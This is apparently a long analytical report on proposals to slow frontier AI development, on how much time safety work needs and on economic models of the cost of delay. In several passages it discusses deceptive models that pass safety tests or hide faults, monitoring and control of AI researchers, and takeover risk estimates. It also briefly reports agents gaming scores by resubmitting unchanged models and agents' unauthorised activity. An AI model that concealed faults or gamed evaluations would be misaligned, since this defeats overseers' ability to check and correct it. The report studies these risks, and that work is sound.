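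Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive. He pointed to Meta's own delay of a model and implied that the industry as a whole need not slow down (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back one product on its own, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about AI that speeds up its own development before release.

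Governments responded less warmly. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Agreement in principle has not yet led to a common limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and says the companies are unlikely to agree on one easily. On 30 November OpenAI suggested thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI began publishing its own figures but said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

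On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. The AI Futures Project suggested a similar rule with a far longer wait, under which companies would use only models at least nine months old for research.

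The mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days absurdly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI would need six more generations of models once it was building its own successors. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Both figures are upper limits, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Even so, judging by the gap between them, Amodei seems to think a company can wait much longer if its rivals have to obey the same rule.

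The companies have only partly kept the promise to admit evaluators. Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October, and in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders would otherwise have had only the company's word for that. But according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

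On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It provides for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump called it corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). None of these provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI, so an auditor could report that a company had followed its own rules even if it was developing AI as fast as it could.

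The accord now has deadlines, however. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The quality of the audits remains uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

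### Restraint or damage control

People who trust the companies can cite cases where they held back. OpenAI stopped using its most capable models with tools for 11 days, although it relies on such models for research, and it abandoned a release that was only weeks away. Anthropic delayed a major training stage although no incident had forced it to. These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of Plan D, in which nobody slows down for any reason.

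A sceptic would answer that most of the pauses followed a failure the company could not ignore. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The pauses were also short, and the companies kept selling the products that earned them money.

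Most of the pauses fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right. The November delay is better evidence, and critics have attacked it for that reason. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The delay was also convenient publicity for Anthropic, which had gone public 11 days before announcing it. Its shares rose on the morning of the announcement, though an index change forced some funds to buy them that day.

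The share listing also supports Anthropic's account. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors, and a false statement there could have led to prosecution or lawsuits. Tech Trenches concedes that something was probably delayed. If a reader began with even odds between the two explanations and thought such a delay twice as likely from a company really willing to hold back, the odds would rise to two to one in favour of that willingness. The delay is therefore some evidence of restraint, but not enough to base a plan on.

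Plan C demands more restraint than OpenAI's pause did. OpenAI paused because of faults it could see, and resumed once it had repaired those it found. Plan C requires a laboratory to stop when its newest system shows no obvious fault but nobody can establish that it is safe, and to stay stopped while a rival gains on it. No company has yet had to give up first place permanently to stay paused, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge that might have required it to. Companies also choose which decisions to disclose, so the public record includes the times they stopped but few of the times they considered stopping and went ahead.

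In January Anthropic must decide whether to begin pretraining. If it begins on schedule, outsiders will not know whether it did so because it had finished the security work or because it had become worried about Google and OpenAI. They could find out if the company's own evaluators were free to publish their judgement before training began.

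## How much time safety work needs

In January Anthropic will have to judge whether its extra weeks of security and alignment work were enough. The alternatives to a negotiated slowdown raise the same question on a larger scale, because they allow different amounts of time for safety work. If that work needs only an extra month or two, a leading laboratory may have enough of a lead to take the time. If it needs years, a company can't provide them alone, and if it needs decades, only a halt or a very long slowdown can.

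The table compares these needs with Lifland's median estimates of takeoff length, as reported by Hamamoto. The last four columns show whether each course would provide enough time if safety work needed a month, a year, five years or thirty years more than racing allows.

| Course | Length of takeoff | Delay compared with racing | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
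| Racing (Plan D) | 1 year | None | No | No | No | No |
| Spending the lead (Plan C) | 1.1 years | 5 weeks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Domestic regulation (Plan C+) | 1.5 years | 6 months | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sabotage by cyberattack (Plan B) | 2 years | 1 year | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Sabotage with physical force (Plan B) | 3 years | 2 years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Negotiated slowdown (Plan A) | 6 years | 5 years | Yes | Yes | Barely | Only with a longer pause |
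| Indefinite halt (Plan S) | No estimate | As long as it lasts | Yes | Yes | If it lasts | If it lasts |

The negotiated slowdown could provide more than five years, because it allows the pause at expert-level AI to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours. The table has no row for the threat of sabotage because it would provide time only while deterrence held.

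### Why a few months might be too few

Kokotajlo thinks safety work will probably take more than a year, partly because faults can stay hidden. OpenAI could respond to the Hugging Face break-in because someone noticed it, but developers cannot respond to a fault that an AI conceals from them.

He also expects delays to add up. Developers may go through several new designs and many training runs before they reach superintelligence, and may have to stop several times to work out what went wrong and train again. Safe methods may also be slower. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an example. Developers can check readable reasoning for signs of bad intent, but models whose reasoning people can't follow may be more efficient. In a verified slowdown, both sides could ban the unreadable design and use more compute to reach the same capability.

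Suppose takeoff would last a year at full speed, but developers have to restart training three times and lose three months each time. If safe methods also make the original year's work take a quarter longer, the total delay is 12 months. That is about ten times the delay Plan C provides, and it would use up all the time gained by a campaign of cyberattacks.

Nobody knows how many restarts developers would need, and without any, the delay in this example would be only three months. Hidden faults also give no basis for estimating how much time is needed, because waiting alone won't reveal them. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to find better ways of detecting them.

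Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. The negotiated slowdown is meant to reach that point in stages. Developers would first have independently trained AIs monitor one another while testers tried to defeat the safeguards. The developers would then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to produce honest AIs at the level of top experts. Those AIs would do most of the remaining alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks this would probably work if governments carried it out very well, but overall he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problems in time.

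### Whether ordinary research could be enough

Greenblatt is more hopeful about ordinary research, by which he means machine-learning experiments that don't depend on a deep new insight. In an online discussion, he guessed that a huge amount of it, done very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of AI takeover from 50 to 5 percent.

He is hopeful partly because people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan he and Larsen wrote for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would keep improving its systems until they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then pause and spend most of its lead making those systems trustworthy and good at safety work, while restricting them closely enough that even a hostile one could do little harm. Finally, it would give them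 the job of building and aligning their successors. If each generation made the next more trustworthy and more competent, people would need to align AIs only once, when the AIs were not far above human ability.

This makes good use of a short lead, but an AI could pass a hidden fault on to every later generation. The AIs would also need some of the lead, since rivals would still be racing. Greenblatt and Larsen call the plan a very rough draft and say that AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. Greenblatt is optimistic about ordinary research, but he does not claim that Plan C is safe. A company with only a few weeks could do only a small part of the research he has in mind.

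Another participant in the online discussion doubted that research could remove 90 percent of the risk, because the methods would tend to fail together. Suppose researchers have five methods, each of which removes 37 percent of the risk that remains. If the methods fail independently, they reduce a 50 percent risk to 5 percent. But suppose all five work only if the AI can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 20 percent chance that it can. The overall risk is then

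0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption could never bring the risk below 10 percent.

### Whether present methods can work at all

MIRI's researchers think present methods share a weakness of this sort. Developers can test a method only on AIs that couldn't take over the world if they tried, and must then rely on it for AIs that could. No safe experiment can reproduce that change. Bridge engineers face a milder version of the problem, but they understand materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone crosses it. Nobody has nearly as good an understanding of how training produces a model's goals. If MIRI is right, doing the same experiments faster or for longer may not help. Researchers would need a new understanding, and nobody can say how long that will take. MIRI's estimate of decades is therefore a guess, and its proposed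 halt has no fixed end date.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI could solve alignment for us, because an AI able to do so might have to be so capable that people would already need a solution before they could trust it. Greenblatt would reply that the AI needs only about the ability of a human expert, and that people can control such an AI and check much of its work. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether an AI capable enough to help would still be weak enough to control.

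MIRI's argument is hard to test because it concerns AIs that don't exist yet. But capability will probably rise in steps, so researchers can see whether their methods keep working as AIs come closer to the dangerous level. A long run of successes would be some evidence against the argument, although the step to the dangerous level would still differ from all the earlier ones.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

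The most detailed evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known faults in other models. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw.

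The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect would score one half on that test. A method that failed to improve the result on even one test scored zero overall. The table gives the best score for each fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
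| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
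| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they improved behaviour in open-ended conversations with an auditing model.

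Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who spent up to eight hours developing each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the people closed 20 percent of the gap on deception. But the agents could learn from each result and try again, which the people could not do. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have done well partly by luck. The difference in cost is more informative, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

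In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The trial is closer to the case that matters, in which an AI aligns a more capable successor. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

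All of this work concerned faults that existing tests can measure. If nobody has thought to test for a fault, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. They didn't check whether the corrections survived extensive further training. In all ten cases, the corrected models also scored lower on following detailed instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could have missed a real loss of about 11 points.

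The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported method. Opus 4.8 made the final judgement about what counted as cheating, though, so it may have missed tricks another model would have noticed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents could outperform people. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as supervisor. People would be in the weaker model's position if they had to supervise AI more capable than themselves, a problem that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls scalable oversight.

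Anthropic sells the models that did well in both studies, so outside evidence is valuable. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This supports the claim that AI can already do useful research, but it concerns research that makes models more capable, which may be easier to automate than safety work. The speedup is also far below the 25-fold speed in the Plan D timeline. In security work, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities after OpenAI's September pause, which suggests that the search by OpenAI's own agents had been incomplete.

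AI might also help people check research whose results are hard to test. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AIs to run experiments on evaluation methods, including methods for judging finished work and for examining how an AI produced it. Better evaluation would let people trust AI with harder research. An AI with hidden goals could try to corrupt these methods, so people would need an independent way to check them from the start.

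### Time, labour and computing power

Delaying takeoff gives safety researchers more calendar time, but they also need people or AIs to do the work and chips to run experiments. *AI 2040*'s supplement estimates all three, and Hamamoto reports the figures.

| Resource | Plan D | Plan A | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 year | 6 years | 6 times |
| Safety researchers' work | 200 years | 1 million years | 5,000 times |
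| Compute for safety, in years of use of one H100 chip | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 times |

By these rough guesses, Plan A relies much more on extra labour and compute than on waiting. The team says in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* that it hopes many people would work with roughly human-level AIs for years and make progress together. The drawback is the compute overhang that Forethought warns about.

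An indefinite halt could provide decades for safety work, but its limits on training would also rule out many safety experiments, and researchers would have weaker AIs to help them. These limits may be acceptable if alignment mainly needs a theory that people can develop by themselves, but if it needs experiments on AIs near human level, another decade without such AIs might add little. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a hypothetical long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to discard most of the safety work they did in that time.

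A laboratory with enough AI researchers could do more research in a month than its staff could do in a year. Fifty people working for a year do 50 years of work. If the laboratory ran 10,000 AI researchers for a month, each working ten times as fast as a person, they would do about 8,300 years of work. But many researchers working at once can't replace steps that must come one after another. Suppose a safety problem needs six rounds of research, each building on the last. In every round, people need five weeks to think, two weeks to train and test a model, and one week to check the results. If AI does the thinking s times as fast, the six rounds take

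6 × (5/s + 2 + 1) weeks.

| Who does the thinking | Thinking in each round | Experiment and checking in each round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 48 weeks |
| AI at 10 times human speed | 3.5 days | 3 weeks | 21 weeks |
| AI at 1,000 times human speed | Under an hour | 3 weeks | 18 weeks |

Despite their 8,300 years of work, the AI researchers would complete only one round in the month. They could explore thousands of ideas, but 50 people each checking one result a week would get through only about 200. More chips would allow more experiments at once and might shorten some training runs, but they wouldn't help much with a test that requires watching an AI work for days. AI could do the checking too, but only if people already trusted it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the limit at this stage, because people would have to hold back more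 capable AIs until they could tell whether the research was correct.

Each agent in Chen and colleagues' study tried about 30 methods in 48 hours, or about 450 a month if it could keep up that pace. At that rate, even Plan C's five weeks would be a long time for correcting faults that show up in quick tests. The slower problem in the example needs six rounds. Even with AI thinking at ten times human speed, five weeks allows only one round, while Plan C+'s six months would allow all six. If the problem needed 20 rounds, they would take 70 weeks, and only physical sabotage or a lasting halt, among the alternatives in the first table, would provide enough time.

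### What evidence should change the estimate

Suppose one team secretly trained harmful goals into several advanced models, and AI researchers who didn't know what the goals were found and removed them within days. If the repairs survived months of further training, and the same methods worked on the next two generations of models, it would be more reasonable to think a few months of safety work might be enough. These results would be better evidence than another improvement on public tests, because the researchers wouldn't know in advance which fault to look for.

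Kokotajlo's estimate of a year or more would gain support if repairs worked but each new design brought faults that forced developers to train again. METR could also measure how much AI speeds up safety research and compare this with the speedup it found at Anthropic. If AI kept speeding up capability research while safety research was still held up by long experiments and human checking, a short slowdown would look less adequate each year.

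MIRI's view would become more likely if models kept improving on safety tests but not in real use, or if planted goals escaped detection even when researchers knew to look for them. The September incident at OpenAI is weak evidence for this view. It came after the company had tightened its controls, but the fault lay at least partly in the controls around the model, so it is little help in judging whether training can give a model the right goals.

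Good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model is safe, because a deceptive model would try to pass them too. If 95 percent of safe models and 90 percent of deceptive ones pass a test, a pass raises the odds that a model is safe by only about 6 percent. If the test instead catches 80 percent of deceptive models, a pass raises those odds nearly fivefold. Researchers can estimate what share a test catches by deliberately planting faults in models, but the estimate will be too high if planted faults are easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

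## What waiting would cost

Even if safety work needs years, people may die during the delay whom a superintelligence could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a superintelligence with the right goals might cure most of the diseases that kill them. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argues that everyone now alive will die even if nobody builds a superintelligence, and he compares building one to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal.

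Delay would also slow economic growth. Scott Alexander supports the negotiated slowdown, but in *Introducing Plan A* he writes that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, because it causes avoidable poverty and death. He also says that other dangers grow while the world waits, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The risk from AI should fall during a delay as these other risks rise, so at some point further delay would do more harm than good. Alexander thinks this point is decades rather than centuries away, but he gives no figures for any of the risks.

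### Growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled part of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c a year, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk while the expected loss of life, δ × v(c), is smaller than the gain, g. People should therefore stop when consumption reaches the level c* at which

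v(c*) = g / δ.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at an annual risk of 1 percent. Then g/δ is 10, and people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. In the model, people should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. At an annual risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, and they shouldn't use the AI at all.

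In Jones's second model the whole risk comes at the start, and people accept it if it is below

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI, if it goes well).

With γ at 2 and his other assumptions, the future without AI is worth 325 years of present consumption for each person now alive. Growth of 10 percent a year raises this to 341.7, which would justify accepting a 4.9 percent risk. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 350, because at this γ the benefit from consumption has a limit. The value would rise much more if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra dollars do. It would then be 458, and the acceptable risk would be 29 percent.

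| γ | Acceptable risk for 10 percent growth | For infinite consumption | For 10 percent growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones says he made up the annual risks, so his results show only how the answer depends on the assumptions. The second model also offers just two choices, using AI at once or never. He accepts that waiting may be better while safety research can still lower the risk. The post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to allow pauses. With a coding error corrected in 2025, it finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

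### When Bostrom would launch

Bostrom's model is mainly about when to launch. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

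When waiting makes the launch safer, the best date comes when a little more safety no longer makes up for the people who die in the meantime. Let p be the risk now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or none if the result is negative. The last column of the table, which follows from the same formula, gives the risk of extinction that people would accept when they stopped waiting.

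| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if the risk is now 20% | If it is now 50% | If it is now 80% | Risk at launch after any delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little, so launching early can be the better choice in this model, even with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone.

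In more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that life after a launch is twice as good and that people value later years somewhat less. He also expects safety work to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. In one scenario, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

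This doesn't support Plan D, which has no pause at the end. Even 1.3 years is more than Lifland's estimates allow under Plan C or C+. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using its lead to pause, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He is warier of pauses imposed by governments, because a national moratorium might exempt the armed forces and push the work into secret military projects, and a worldwide ban might become permanent. He also warns that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

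The averages don't show that people of different ages have conflicting interests. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years.

### People not yet born

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people already alive and leaves future generations to later work. In a reply under the paper's online version, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that this is the correct view.

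In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through the nearby galaxies could support so many people that, even on his most cautious estimate, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction would lose them all. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that figure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

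The two papers are consistent. The earlier one said that anyone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit. A reader who gives future generations even modest weight will find most of the delays in the 2026 paper too short.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper also leaves out what living people want for their descendants and whether they have agreed to the risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He suspects, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, people value extra centuries much less than Bostrom assumes, and Bostrom's method would imply longer delays.

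### When another year stops paying

A simpler calculation can cover both views. Suppose that launching now has a chance p of ending in catastrophe. Waiting a year lowers that chance by x, but exposes the world to a chance y of some other catastrophe that is just as bad. The chance of success is 1 − p now and (1 − y)(1 − p + x) after a year, so waiting pays if

x > y(1 − p) / (1 − y).

When y is small, this is close to y(1 − p). *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs safety gains against background danger. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

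If p is 20 percent and y is 0.1 percent, a year of waiting must lower the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. If y is 1 percent, the reduction must exceed about 0.8 points. If the first year of safety work lowers the risk by two points, waiting that year is worthwhile in both cases, but the best total delay depends on how quickly later gains shrink.

| Each year's gain, compared with the year before | Best delay if y is 0.1% | Risk from AI left | Best delay if y is 1% | Risk from AI left |
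|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 years | 0.9% | 8 years | 8.6% |
| 75% | 11 years | 12.3% | 3 years | 15.4% |
| 50% | 5 years | 16.1% | 2 years | 17% |

In the first row, 29 years of waiting would raise the overall chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. In the last row, with y at 1 percent, two years would raise it only from 80 to 81 percent.

The table assumes that progress shrinks smoothly. If MIRI is right that alignment needs a new understanding, research might achieve almost nothing for 15 years and then cut the risk from 20 to 2 percent. Someone who judged each year separately would give up at the start. Yet waiting 15 years would raise the chance of success to 97 percent if y were 0.1 percent, and to 84 percent if it were 1 percent. But nobody could know beforehand whether the breakthrough would come.

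What y includes depends on whose interests count. For future generations, it includes only disasters that end civilisation or permanently cripple it, so a nuclear war from which survivors recovered would count for little. For people alive today, it includes ordinary deaths, which on Bostrom's figures come to about 2.5 percent a year. A first-year gain of two points would then only just break even.

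The size of y also depends on how a country gains the time. Suppose physical sabotage of a rival gained two years but brought a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. Even at the rate in the first row of the table, two years of safety work would remove only 3.8 points of risk, so the added risk of war would lower the chance of success from 80 to 79.6 percent. Two years gained by agreement would allow the same work without that danger.

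### What people could have while they waited

All these models assume that waiting means going without AI's benefits. Alexander replies that people would get most of them anyway. He thinks the expert-level AI available under the negotiated slowdown could cure cancer by 2035 and make the economy grow faster than most opponents of a slowdown expect. He concedes that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

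If Alexander is right, the case for gambling on more powerful AI is much weaker. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, people accept a 29 percent risk mainly to live longer. If safer AI could halve the death rate by itself, the future without the gamble would be worth 438 years of consumption instead of 325, and the acceptable risk would fall to 4.3 percent.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of general human ability would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take years to reach most patients. But a superintelligence's treatments might need trials too, and a slowdown would let some of that testing happen while alignment research continued. Bostrom also finds that lower death rates would justify a longer pause. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause in his scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting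 risk of 50 percent. It would be almost 15 years for people who discounted the future at half his usual rate.

The table multiplies the current death rate by Lifland's estimates of how much longer takeoff would last than under racing. The resulting totals are close to an upper limit on the lives that could be lost by waiting, because the calculation assumes that racing would succeed and that all deaths would then stop at once.

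| Course | Delay | Deaths in that time | AI available meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending the lead (Plan C) | 5 weeks | 6 million | Existing models and rivals' new ones |
| Domestic regulation (Plan C+) | 6 months | 31 million | Existing models, perhaps with more compute for customers |
| Sabotage by cyberattack (Plan B) | 1 year | 62 million | Existing models, with possible outages |
| Sabotage with physical force (Plan B) | 2 years | 124 million | Existing models, with fewer data centres to run them |
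| Negotiated slowdown (Plan A) | 5 years | 310 million | Better models, up to the level of top experts |
| Indefinite halt (Plan S) | No fixed end | 620 million per decade | Existing models and probably narrow medical systems |

Alexander's reply works best for the negotiated slowdown, which has the longest delay after a halt but also lets AI improve the most in the meantime. It matters little for Plans C and C+, because their delays are so short. Under Plan C+, rules that reserve most compute for customers could give people more AI at first than racing would. The reply is weaker for sabotage, because attacks and retaliation could destroy the data centres that run existing models. The threat alone would leave those models in use, but only while deterrence held.

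Under a halt, hospitals and companies would probably go on finding new uses for existing AI, but people would give up the AI systems capable of expert-level research that Alexander's hopes for medicine depend on. How much people would lose depends on what narrow medical systems could do without them. If those systems did little to slow ageing and the halt lasted 30 years, most people now over 60 would die before it ended.

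## The published risk estimates compared

Death rates give a rough estimate of the harm a delay would do. Its benefit depends on how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe, for which we have only forecasters' guesses. The fullest set is Eli Lifland's, in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. This report takes his figures from Hamamoto's account of the supplement as it stood on 4 October 2026. The *AI 2040* team was still correcting its supplements in late September, so later versions may differ slightly.

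### Lifland's comparison

Lifland assumes that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. He estimates the chance that people avoid a misaligned takeover and the chance that the future turns out great. Both figures are medians over the ways governments and companies might carry out the plan. The table converts the first figure into a chance of losing control. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen (Halstead gave none).

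| Course | Loss of control | Great future | Neither | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown (Plan A) | 28% | 42% | 30% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage (Plan B) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation (Plan C+) | 55% | 25% | 20% | 8–25% |
| Spending the lead (Plan C) | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Racing (Plan D) | 75% | 10% | 15% | 25–50% |

Lifland puts the chance that people lose control of AI at more than one in four, even under the plan the team recommends. The "neither" column covers futures in which people keep control of AI but things still go badly or only moderately well, for example under a dictatorship or after a war. Its figures are approximate because subtracting one median from another doesn't give an exact result. Lifland calls all the figures rough best guesses and says the recommendation doesn't depend on the details. He is confident only that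 the slowdown is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The reduction in risk isn't proportional to the time gained. Spending the lead gains only about five weeks over racing but lowers the risk of losing control by 15 percentage points. Domestic regulation adds almost five more months but lowers the risk by only another 5 points. The first weeks of safety work may well be the most valuable, but they are unlikely to be three times as valuable as the next five months. A company willing to give up part of its lead would probably be more careful in other ways too, and some of the 15 points must come from that. If so, a law that forced a reckless company to wait five weeks would lower the risk by much less.

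### Figures that measure other things

In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his Plan A and 75 percent under his Plan E. The 7 percent is far lower than Lifland's 28 percent, but it assumes about ten years for safety work, whereas Lifland's figure is for a middling attempt that gains about five. Lifland also gives a figure of 75 percent, but for Plan D, whereas Greenblatt's is for Plan E, with almost no safety effort.

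According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also said in his July interview that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A was roughly 15 percent, and that the authors put the chance of the plan being adopted at 5 to 20 percent. The supplement's range for adoption is 3 to 15 percent. The interview range is probably higher because it covers Plan A "or something like it", which would include deals that the supplement may count elsewhere.

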